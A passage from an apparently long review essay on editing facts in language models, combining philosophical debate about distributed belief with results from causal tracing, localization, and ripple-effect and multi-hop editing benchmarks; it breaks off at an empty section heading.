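Ramsey and colleagues left open whether human memory works this way. They also limited their argument to networks that spread information widely, have single units with no clear meaning, and are proposed as accounts of thinking itself and not just of the hardware beneath it. Early critics, including Dennett, objected that such networks might learn fifteen or twenty statements but could never learn even a few thousand. That objection no longer holds, because large language models learn far more. It is less clear whether these models meet the argument's conditions, since Geva and colleagues found that single units respond to recognisable patterns.

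### Separate facts in shared weights

Another objection is that facts might be separate even if they share weights. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but replied that critics had to show it was likely to exist. Locate-then-edit methods are, in effect, attempts to find such an encoding.

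A small matrix shows how such an encoding could work. Let

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first matrix in the sum sends the key (1, 1) to (2, 4) and the second sends the key (1, −1) to (4, −2). Each ignores the other's key, so *W* stores both associations, and each of its four numbers contains something from both. Now add a correction for the first:

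$$W' = W + \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now returns (6, 0), while (1, −1) still returns (4, −2). The edit changed all four numbers in the matrix but only one of the two associations.

This works because the two keys are at right angles. The output for a key that overlaps with the edited one, such as (1, 0), still changes, as it did under ROME. If a matrix stores more associations than it has independent directions, some of their keys must overlap. The separateness of facts is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to measure it because they can't infer it from shared weights alone.

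Other critics looked for discrete beliefs in the activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each statement has its own point, and perhaps that point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs persist even when we aren't thinking about them. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a network like theirs has only one pattern of activity at a time. A transformer has many hidden states at once, but they don't contain everything it has learned, so the reply still applies to anyone who looks for standing beliefs in the activations.

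Dennett was more sympathetic to the idea of finding sentence-like items for judgements, the thoughts a person has one at a time. A finite system could represent any of infinitely many thoughts if it only had to represent one at a time. But he warned that judgements can misrepresent beliefs, as when someone sincerely judges that a man is innocent while believing him guilty. So a researcher who could read every active judgement in a network might still not know what it believed.

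The critics' last suggestion was that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separately active. In a network like theirs, nothing would make it true that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active on one occasion while his disposition about the hotel was not.

Experiments can now address this question better than they could in 1990. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a running model changed a concept rather than a belief, but a similar method might show which of two stored facts a model used in a particular inference.

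### Beliefs as patterns

One can also accept everything Ramsey and colleagues say about storage and still reject their conclusion. Dennett rejects their assumption that a belief would have to be a separate part of the system. A grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show 10 a.m. without sharing any physical feature. Likewise, he argues, two people who believe that snow is white needn't share a brain state, or even anything like a program. They are alike in that others can predict their behaviour by attributing the belief to them. He later called regularities of this kind "real patterns". The most defensible form of the pattern view combines this account of belief with distributed storage.

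One worry is that beliefs are too easy to attribute. In a blog post about the psychology of language models, Wilder notes that an observer can make any behaviour look rational by attributing bizarre enough beliefs to the system. He thinks such attributions are useful only when measured against the beliefs a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances. By that standard, a system has no beliefs if its responses in one situation reveal nothing about its responses in another.

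The account also gives up the common-sense assumption that when two explanations fit all of a person's behaviour, one of them must still be true. Dennett imagines an art critic who praises his son's mediocre paintings. The critic may secretly know that they are poor, or love may have blinded him to their faults, and both explanations fit everything he will ever do. Dennett doubts that one of them must be true, and he would presumably say the same about Clouseau if nothing in Clouseau's behaviour showed which belief he had used.

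On the pattern view, an edit succeeds if the model's answers and decisions come to fit the new claim, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to that claim alone.

### What one sentence leaves open

More recently, researchers who work on editing have raised similar doubts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational thinker should respond to new information. Their preprint lists 12 open problems, and the journal version lists 13. The problems fall into three groups, which concern what an edit should achieve, how to build tests for it, and whether models have editable beliefs at all.

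Several problems in the first group arise because an edit doesn't determine what else the model should believe. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so nobody can say what probability the model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Even a simple negative claim has this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places he or she might live.

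The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple should count as evidence for it. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unseen object and every raven so far was black, but it hardly matters if countless objects remain unseen. Two rational thinkers with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. Researchers who don't know a model's background beliefs can't tell whether a surprising answer after an edit is a mistake.

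Extreme edits are even harder to judge. A developer might try to make a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, to show that a method can change even the core of Quine's web. But no one knows how the edited model should then answer related questions, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, so no one can score its answers.

Edits also lack context. A typical edit consists of a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, "London", without the source or evidence that people use to decide what a claim means and whether to accept it. A developer might want a model to accept all of the developer's edits but resist false claims from users, and the standard tests don't distinguish the two cases. Finally, a thinker who worked out every consequence of every new fact would have no time for anything else, so perfect coherence can't be the only goal.

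These problems also make it hard to build tests. Experts might reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered animal is to be venomous if it turns out to be a vertebrate, and averaging their answers could hide the disagreement. Some test items are too vague to have a right answer, and CounterFact treats "actor" as Tom Hanks's only profession. Most tests also insert falsehoods, though in practice editing is needed to correct errors. As models learn more, their remaining errors are on harder questions, for which it is difficult to collect reliable answers.

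### Whose belief would an edit change?

The last group of problems would remain even if researchers agreed on the consequences of every fact. A language model learns from text by many authors who disagree with each other, so it might be less like one thinker than a simulator of many, producing whatever a given speaker would say. On that account, the beliefs belong to the speakers it imitates. An edit might then change what one speaker says about the Space Needle but not what the others say, so that the new answer disappears when a prompt brings out a different speaker.

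Later training complicates this picture, because developers reward models for truthful and consistent answers. Some philosophers, Hofweber among them, argue that this training is enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues reply that nobody knows how far it goes towards producing them. When an edit fails to generalise, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training text without trying to be consistent. Wilder raises the same difficulty about who the believer is, which could be the base model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with an entire conversation.

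A model might also be more like a database, which does not reconcile its own entries. If two entries conflict, the people who maintain the database have to resolve it. If models are like this, someone who changes one entry has no reason to expect the others to adjust.

A model may have beliefs of its own but no way of revising them that an edit could use. Standard editing raises the probability of a new answer through a few steps of training. Hase and colleagues ask why that should amount to rationally accepting a new fact, when neither the original training nor the later feedback required the model to update its beliefs over time. Dennett's point about endorsement is similar, since a surgeon who wires in a belief also bypasses whatever process would normally lead someone to accept it. Experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. Their models sometimes learned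 more from sources that had proved informative, which looks like a rudimentary way of weighing evidence.

It is unclear how to edit a model's degree of confidence. A model could express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 1. Editing one may leave the other unchanged. Training on human feedback may have shifted models from the first way to the second, but researchers can't easily check this without already knowing how confident the model is.

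### What the view predicts about edits

If the claim about content is right, narrow edits should fail when the model is questioned further. Like Tom in the bar, an edited model should give the new answer and then contradict it, or repeat it without being able to use it. Edits should work better when they change many connected answers together, so the pattern view and the learning view both favour training on varied documents over rewriting one association.

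If the claim about storage is right, edits should have side effects, these side effects should grow as edits accumulate, and no single place in the network should be the right one to edit. The same fact should also take different forms in separately trained networks. The grafting experiments gave a mixed result on this last prediction, because success depended on how closely related the two networks were.

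The first set of predictions is harder to refute than it looks. If an edit changes only one answer, a holist can say that it didn't change a belief, and if it changes many, that it changed many beliefs. To make the predictions testable, holists have to specify in advance which other answers must change. Hase and colleagues do this in an artificial setting, by comparing edited models with an ideal reasoner. The storage claim is easier to refute. There would be strong evidence against it if researchers could repeatedly edit one fact through a small, identifiable change to the weights, and the answers that depend on that fact changed accordingly while all others stayed the same.

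## Does knowing where a fact is recalled tell you where to edit it?

The storage view predicts that an edit works best in the layers where the network stores the fact. In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing found the strongest effects in the middle layers, and ROME's edits worked best there too, but these were averages over many facts. If tracing places the Space Needle's location at layer 5 and another landmark's at layer 18, someone who trusts tracing should edit each fact at its own layer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether this helps.

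They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because only a fact the model recalls can be located. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at each of nine layers separately, and scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how far it raised the false answer's probability.

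Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but this made little difference to whether edits succeeded. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with strong tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

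The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was the gap between the last layer and the rest, and there was little else for tracing to predict. Paraphrases are a fairer test because success on them varied more. On paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

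The result also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were strongest in just a few layers, in case most facts are too spread out for tracing to help. Even for these facts, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points.

### Why editing works away from the traced layers

One possible explanation is that tracing and editing have different goals. Tracing restores the true answer when the prompt is corrupted, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, including erasing the true answer and strengthening it. The closest match to tracing was Fact Forcing, which has the same input and goal but little practical use. In this task, the researcher adds noise to "The Space Needle" and changes the weights until the model answers "Seattle"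 anyway.

| Task and editing method | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact, MEMIT | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Erase a fact, ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact Forcing, ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Fact Forcing with fine-tuning produced the clearest link between tracing and editing success, but tracing still added only about 3 percentage points. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

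Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, because a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave this hypothesis for others to test. They also note, however, that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues had relied on evidence that swapping layers does little harm.

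"Where the fact is" can mean three different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose layers 5 and 16 each add 4 points in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris", no other layer adds anything, and the model gives whichever answer has the higher score.

- Both layers carry the information. If a researcher corrupts both and then repairs either one, "Seattle" is ahead again.
- Neither layer is needed. If a researcher removes one, "Seattle" still leads by 4 points.
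- Layer 10 carries nothing about the Space Needle, but a researcher can overwrite the answer there. An edit that adds 12 points for "Paris" puts "Paris" ahead by 4.

Real layers are less independent than this, because each one responds to what the earlier layers have added. Still, causal tracing mainly tests where information is carried, and editing requires knowing where it can be overwritten. Hase and colleagues also tested where information is needed by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell, but the size of that drop didn't predict edit success either.

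Tracing was more useful for choosing which token to edit. It identified the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there on average. The best layer also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Edits at later layers generally changed GPT-J's overall description of the subject less, even though edits at earlier layers scored better on the usual measures.

### What a successful edit proves about location

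Researchers often reason in the other direction. They edit one place, see the expected change, and conclude that the place held whatever they changed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. An earlier method used probes to choose 16 heads and added a fixed vector at each, which made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that similar vectors at 16 random heads had much less effect, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

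Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. With these stronger edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, which kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores. Both sets came close to the result of training all the model's attention layers. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these were each enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probing.

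Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a single fact, so the result may not apply to a fact about the Space Needle. But it weakens the argument that facts must be stored in the middle layers since ROME edits work well there.

Another doubt is whether what these methods find is specific to facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the knowledge-neuron method to look for a rule of grammar instead of a fact. They tested mainly BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The method picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones it finds for facts, and about as easy to isolate.

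When Niu and colleagues suppressed the plural neuron, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less probable. So did "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron's effect apparently reflected which words tend to occur together. Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect, reversing the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

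ROME's edits were similarly tied to particular words. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. That goes further than their evidence, because a store of associations could hold both facts and grammar, and the model could still rely on some of those associations when it uses a fact. But the experiment shows that finding a few influential neurons isn't enough to identify a belief.

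Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results of Hase and colleagues but reject their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help change its behaviour. They think the mistake was to focus on MLP layers and ignore the rest of the process that produces an answer.

### Locating the lookup step

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for that reply. Like Meng and colleagues, Guo and colleagues distinguish a lookup step, in which MLP layers add facts about the subject, from a later extraction step, which turns the requested fact into an answer. They argue that methods like causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the final answer, tend to pick out the extraction step. Editing that step could leave the old fact in the hidden states, and a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

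Their main experiment used 1,567 athletes who played basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup step, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the model associate 16 or 64 of the athletes with a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in parts of the network chosen by causal tracing and other methods, and fine-tuned the whole network. They ran these tests on three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

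The edits had been trained on sentences to complete, so multiple-choice questions tested whether the change went beyond that format. In this test, editing the lookup layers beat every other choice of where to edit by more than 40% at producing the new sport. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases in CounterFact. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the athletes' old sports from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Lookup edits removed more of this information and made the old sports harder to bring back by retraining. The advantage of lookup edits was much smaller when Guo and colleagues edited the model to treat every player of one sport as a golfer.

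These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing a fact shows which layer to edit for that fact, and mostly scored the answer to the original prompt. Guo and colleagues located a step that many facts share and tested questions in a new format. Knowing where the model generally looks up facts may therefore be useful, even if tracing can't show where in that mechanism a particular fact is stored, such as the Space Needle's location. The lookup step is also much the same process that ROME was designed to change, so these results support the storage view's account of recall, though not the use of causal tracing as a guide to editing.

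### Two routes to the same fact

Tracing and editing might also give different results because a network can reach a fact in more than one way. Replacing a hidden state also replaces everything earlier layers put into it, so it is hard to tell whether a layer retrieved the fact or only passed it on. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, published at ICLR in 2026, avoids this problem by replacing weights instead. The researchers start with two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on new facts and one not. As the model processes a prompt, they use the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at others.

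They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on invented films, then gave prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right co-star was among the five most probable next tokens. Fine-tuned weights turned out to matter in two places:

- At the first actor's name, they could add the co-star to the hidden state, and the original weights could then extract the answer later. This is the enrichment route.
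- At the last token, they could retrieve the co-star even though the original weights had processed the name. This is the recall route.

Sometimes one route was enough. Using fine-tuned weights in both places nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. This is stronger evidence than causal tracing provides, because it shows that the two places are nearly sufficient and that at least one of them is necessary.

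The researchers also separated the new facts from the general skill of answering this kind of question. They trained one model on each pair of actors in both orders and another on only one order. Language models usually fail to infer the reverse of a fact they have learned, so the second model had learned the task but not the tested answers. In Gemma and Llama, most of the fact-specific computation in the recall route took place in the late MLPs and in the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. The other attention weights could come from the second model. At least in this small case, part of the mechanism could be separated from the content.

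GPT-2 XL, which supplied much of the original evidence for the storage view, seemed to have the strongest enrichment route, while Gemma and Llama had much stronger recall routes. An editing method designed around GPT-2 XL could therefore miss part of how newer models retrieve a fact. However, the experiments covered only small models and recently learned facts, and both routes were weaker when the researchers trained Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about real films.

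### Re-tests in newer models

Some recent work suggests that a fact doesn't have one fixed layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Space Needle's location at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the layer tracing identifies depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

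Further training can also move the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect. *Moir* (2026) found that it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of the rule in layers 13 to 15. Both papers still use tracing to choose layers, despite the criticism. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts that tracing predicts edit success poorly, and chooses layers using gradients for both the old and the new fact.

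Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. In one of them, LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Three localization methods agreed with one another in both models, so the mismatch in Dream wasn't specific to causal tracing. The correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

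The practical benefit of tracing can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 in either the last three layers or the layers that tracing selected. Using the traced layers raised the score on the target requests from 94.8 to 95.2. It also raised the score on a finer-grained test of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the score on a similar test of whether other answers stayed the same from 19.8 to 17.4.

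Studying recall can also improve an editor by showing what the network uses as its key. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA's first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's hidden state before the early MLPs look up the fact. "Is located in" and "can be found in" would therefore produce different keys for the Space Needle. Their editor averages over many partly hidden versions of a statement, in both directions. After editing, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. A matched editor without the partly hidden relations did worse on paraphrases, so the improvement came at least partly from knowing what the key contains, not just which layers to change.

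The weakness of all these studies is that nobody knows where the facts really are. Judging one localization method by another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem with a test model in which the researchers choose which weights will store some information before the model learns it. The paper is about unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model, and it cites a 2025 finding that success in unlearning, as in editing, doesn't depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select.

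Where a fact is recalled may also matter less than how much its representation overlaps with those of other facts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With all three methods, unlearning the chosen material did less harm to other knowledge in models that represented different pieces of knowledge more separately.

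### Consequences for the four views

The evidence counts most against the simplest storage view, in which tracing finds a fact's single location and an editor should change the fact there. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which many facts share a lookup step and the network may store parts of one fact in several places. The athlete experiments support the weaker version, because editing the lookup step changed answers in a format the edits hadn't used.

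The pattern view correctly predicted that no single place would be the right one to edit. But a fact that can be edited in many places may still be a separate fact. For example, a network with two complete copies of the Space Needle's location would also give confusing tracing results.

The state view gains a little support, because causal tracing is more reliable for showing what is active during a run than for showing where facts are stored. Defenders of the learning view can point out that ordinary training set up both the enrichment and the recall route without anyone having to locate either. Someone who edits one by hand may leave the other unchanged.

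A test model like LACUNA's could change this assessment. The storage view would be much stronger if a localization method could find the right weights for each fact without being told where they are, and if edits to those weights worked better than equally well-optimised edits elsewhere, including on reworded questions and new formats. If edits elsewhere worked just as well even when researchers knew the true location, knowing a fact's location would be little help in deciding where to edit it.

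## Does an edited fact carry over to what follows from it?

An edit can't spread to other facts unless the model reliably gives the new answer in ordinary use, and the usual tests overstate how well it does. When the new answer has several tokens, researchers often use teacher forcing, which means they give the model the question plus the correct opening of the answer and check only whether it predicts the next token. Asked whom Grete Stern married, the model could get credit for "Coppola" after the researcher has supplied "Horacio", even if it would have begun with a different name. The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the right answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

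In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of scoring with ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, and used editing methods to correct answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had got wrong. The edits scored an average of 95.6% on the usual test, but 38.9% when the models wrote freely until they stopped on their own. Scores on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the gap.

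To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the test at a time. These are their results for Llama 3, with instructions in the prompt:

| How they scored the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct opening words supplied | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model writes its own words, cut to the length of the right answer | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, but with no credit for partly correct answers | 78.3% | 70.4% |
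| Model writes until it stops by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing accounts for part of the drop, but the largest part comes from letting the model continue past the answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another gave the expected answer, "April 1st", and added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

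The first model seems to have the new content but has trouble stopping, which is a fault in the mechanism. The second contradicts itself, so it is less clear that it has the content at all. The realistic test counts both as errors, so it probably underestimates how many facts the edits inserted. The usual test overestimates how many of them a user could rely on.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

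Suppose an edit passes the realistic test, and the model's answers consistently place the Space Needle in Paris. The model should then also give France as the tower's country, Central European Time as its time zone, and the Eiffel Tower instead of Pike Place Market as a nearby sight. Its answers about the tower's height and architect should stay the same.

As holists would expect, the edit doesn't settle the answers to other questions, such as which city held the 1962 world's fair, for which the tower was built. A sound test has to exclude such questions.

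Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, sorted consequences in this way for thousands of edits. They call the changes that ought to follow from an edit its ripple effects, and their benchmark RippleEdits. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database of subject, relation and object triples, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother. The tests stay within two steps of the edited fact. The abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets described in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions.

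There are six types of test. Four of them apply easily to the Space Needle, and the table shows how often GPT-2 XL answered questions of each type correctly after an edit:

| Type of test | Example after the move to Paris | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Space Needle in? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | What is the time zone of the Space Needle's city? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
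| Compositionality II | Which city is the restaurant at the top of the Space Needle in? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | Who designed the Space Needle? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The other two types are subject aliasing and preservation. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, then Prince Roger Nelson, his full name, should have the same brother (aliasing), and Prince should keep his sister Tyka (preservation). The models scored at least 86.8% on aliasing in every setting, so the edits generally carried over to other names for the same subject.

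The relation specificity scores are the most worrying. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The right answers to these questions don't change, so a harmless edit would have left the score at 100%, but the model got fewer than 40% right. The standard neighbourhood test misses this kind of damage.

Across all the models and subsets, the three editing methods had average scores between 38% and 66%. Popular subjects were harder in one respect, logical generalization. When ROME edited GPT-J, it scored 53.8% on this for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on each edit to a popular subject.

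Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, and the model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27% of them. The rest were either a response like "unknown" or an answer that was neither the old one nor the new one. So the edits did affect the models' answers about related facts, but often didn't make them correct.

### Telling the model instead

The researchers also tried leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This simple method did best. On the random subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX averaged 81.0% and 58.3%.

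LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, which suggests that much of the failure lies in how ROME inserts a fact. But a model asked to imagine that the Space Needle is in Paris may only be supposing it, and only until the prompt ends, so the comparison may not be between two ways of producing a belief.

Later papers disagree about which consequences of an edit are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says models do worst on the two compositionality tests, which need two steps, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging. In GPT-2 XL, the hardest kind depended on the editing method: MEND did worst on compositionality and ROME on logical generalization.

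*ChainEdit* also mentions two attempts to explain which facts an edit affects. One links useful ripple effects to the similarity between the training gradients of the edited fact and the related fact. The other proposes that an edit is more likely to change unrelated facts whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them, are similar to the edited fact's. If both are right, an edit spreads according to how the network represents facts, which only sometimes matches what follows logically.

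### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, home of the film studio Pixar. After them, the model has to go from *WALL-E* to Watt, then to his employer, the University of Glasgow, and then to Beijing.

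The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the model as correct if it got any of them right. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering.

| GPT-J | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the full question | With written steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
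| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After the edits, GPT-J could usually state each fact but rarely combined them. The unedited model also failed more than half of the questions, although it knew all the facts. Relative to that baseline, the model edited with ROME kept about 18% of the original ability when answering directly and about 50% when writing out its steps. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model can use each intermediate answer, such as "James Watt", as the subject of the next question.

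The position of the edited fact in the chain could also matter. ROME calculates its key from the subject's name. The question "What is the time zone of the Space Needle's city?" contains that name, so the edited matrix should respond to it. The question "Which city has the tower that appears in the opening titles of *Frasier*?" doesn't, so the model would first have to identify the tower internally, and by then it may have passed the layer that holds the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two cases separately, with 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. For each case, it measures accuracy on the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question, to distinguish a failed edit from a failure to combine the two facts. It also tries repeating the same edit in several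 layers.

The RippleEdits results give this explanation little support, at least for GPT-2 XL. ROME scored almost the same on Compositionality I, which puts the edited fact first, as on Compositionality II, which puts it second.

### Is the edit at fault, or the reasoning?

The *MQuAKE* baseline supports a common defence of editing methods. If an unedited model knows two facts but can't combine them, it seems unfair to blame the editing method when the model fails to combine an edited fact with another. The edit might have changed the belief, and the model might be poor at drawing conclusions.

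Comparing accuracy before and after an edit helps, but it can make the unedited model look better at reasoning than it is. GPT-J may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States. If so, it could name the country without ever deriving it from the city. No training text places the Space Needle in France, so after the edit the model has to derive the country, possibly for the first time. RippleEdits has the same problem, even though it includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

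Stating the new fact in the prompt is a better control, because the model still has to derive the consequence. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach with true facts in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 1,500 problems, divided equally among multi-step questions from Wikidata, programming and mathematics. They first asked a model about each fact a problem required, ten times per fact, to find out which ones it didn't know. They then supplied the missing facts, in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and gave it the full problem. To pass, the model had to reach the right answer through reasoning that agreed with every required fact.

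| Model, Wikidata questions | No help | Missing facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Qwen3 could evidently do the reasoning, so its failure after fine-tuning came from how the training delivered the facts. The fine-tuning may have failed to teach the facts at all, or taught them in a form the model couldn't use. Llama 3.2 didn't benefit from the facts even when they were in the prompt, so we can learn little about the fine-tuning from its results. Feng and colleagues didn't test ROME or similar editors, but anyone who attributes a missing consequence to an editor needs a comparison like this for the model being edited.

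With the facts in the prompt, Llama 3.2 gave the right final answer to 34.0% of the Wikidata questions, but its reasoning agreed with all the facts in only 13.2%. A model can believe that the wrong person is president and still name the right birthplace for the president's spouse, if both spouses were born in the same place.

In programming, the weak point was the reasoning itself. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, used all the required facts correctly in 77.0% of the problems but passed only 40.6%. Mistakes also accumulated across the three subjects. The models' reasoning first went wrong on 7.9% to 14.6% of the required facts, and it went wrong on another 7.6% to 32.2% after an earlier error.

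Irrelevant facts in the prompt made some models less accurate. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 problems at once, the smallest Qwen3 model's pass rate on the Wikidata questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. Putting every update in the prompt is therefore not always a practical alternative to editing.

### Models that reason before they answer

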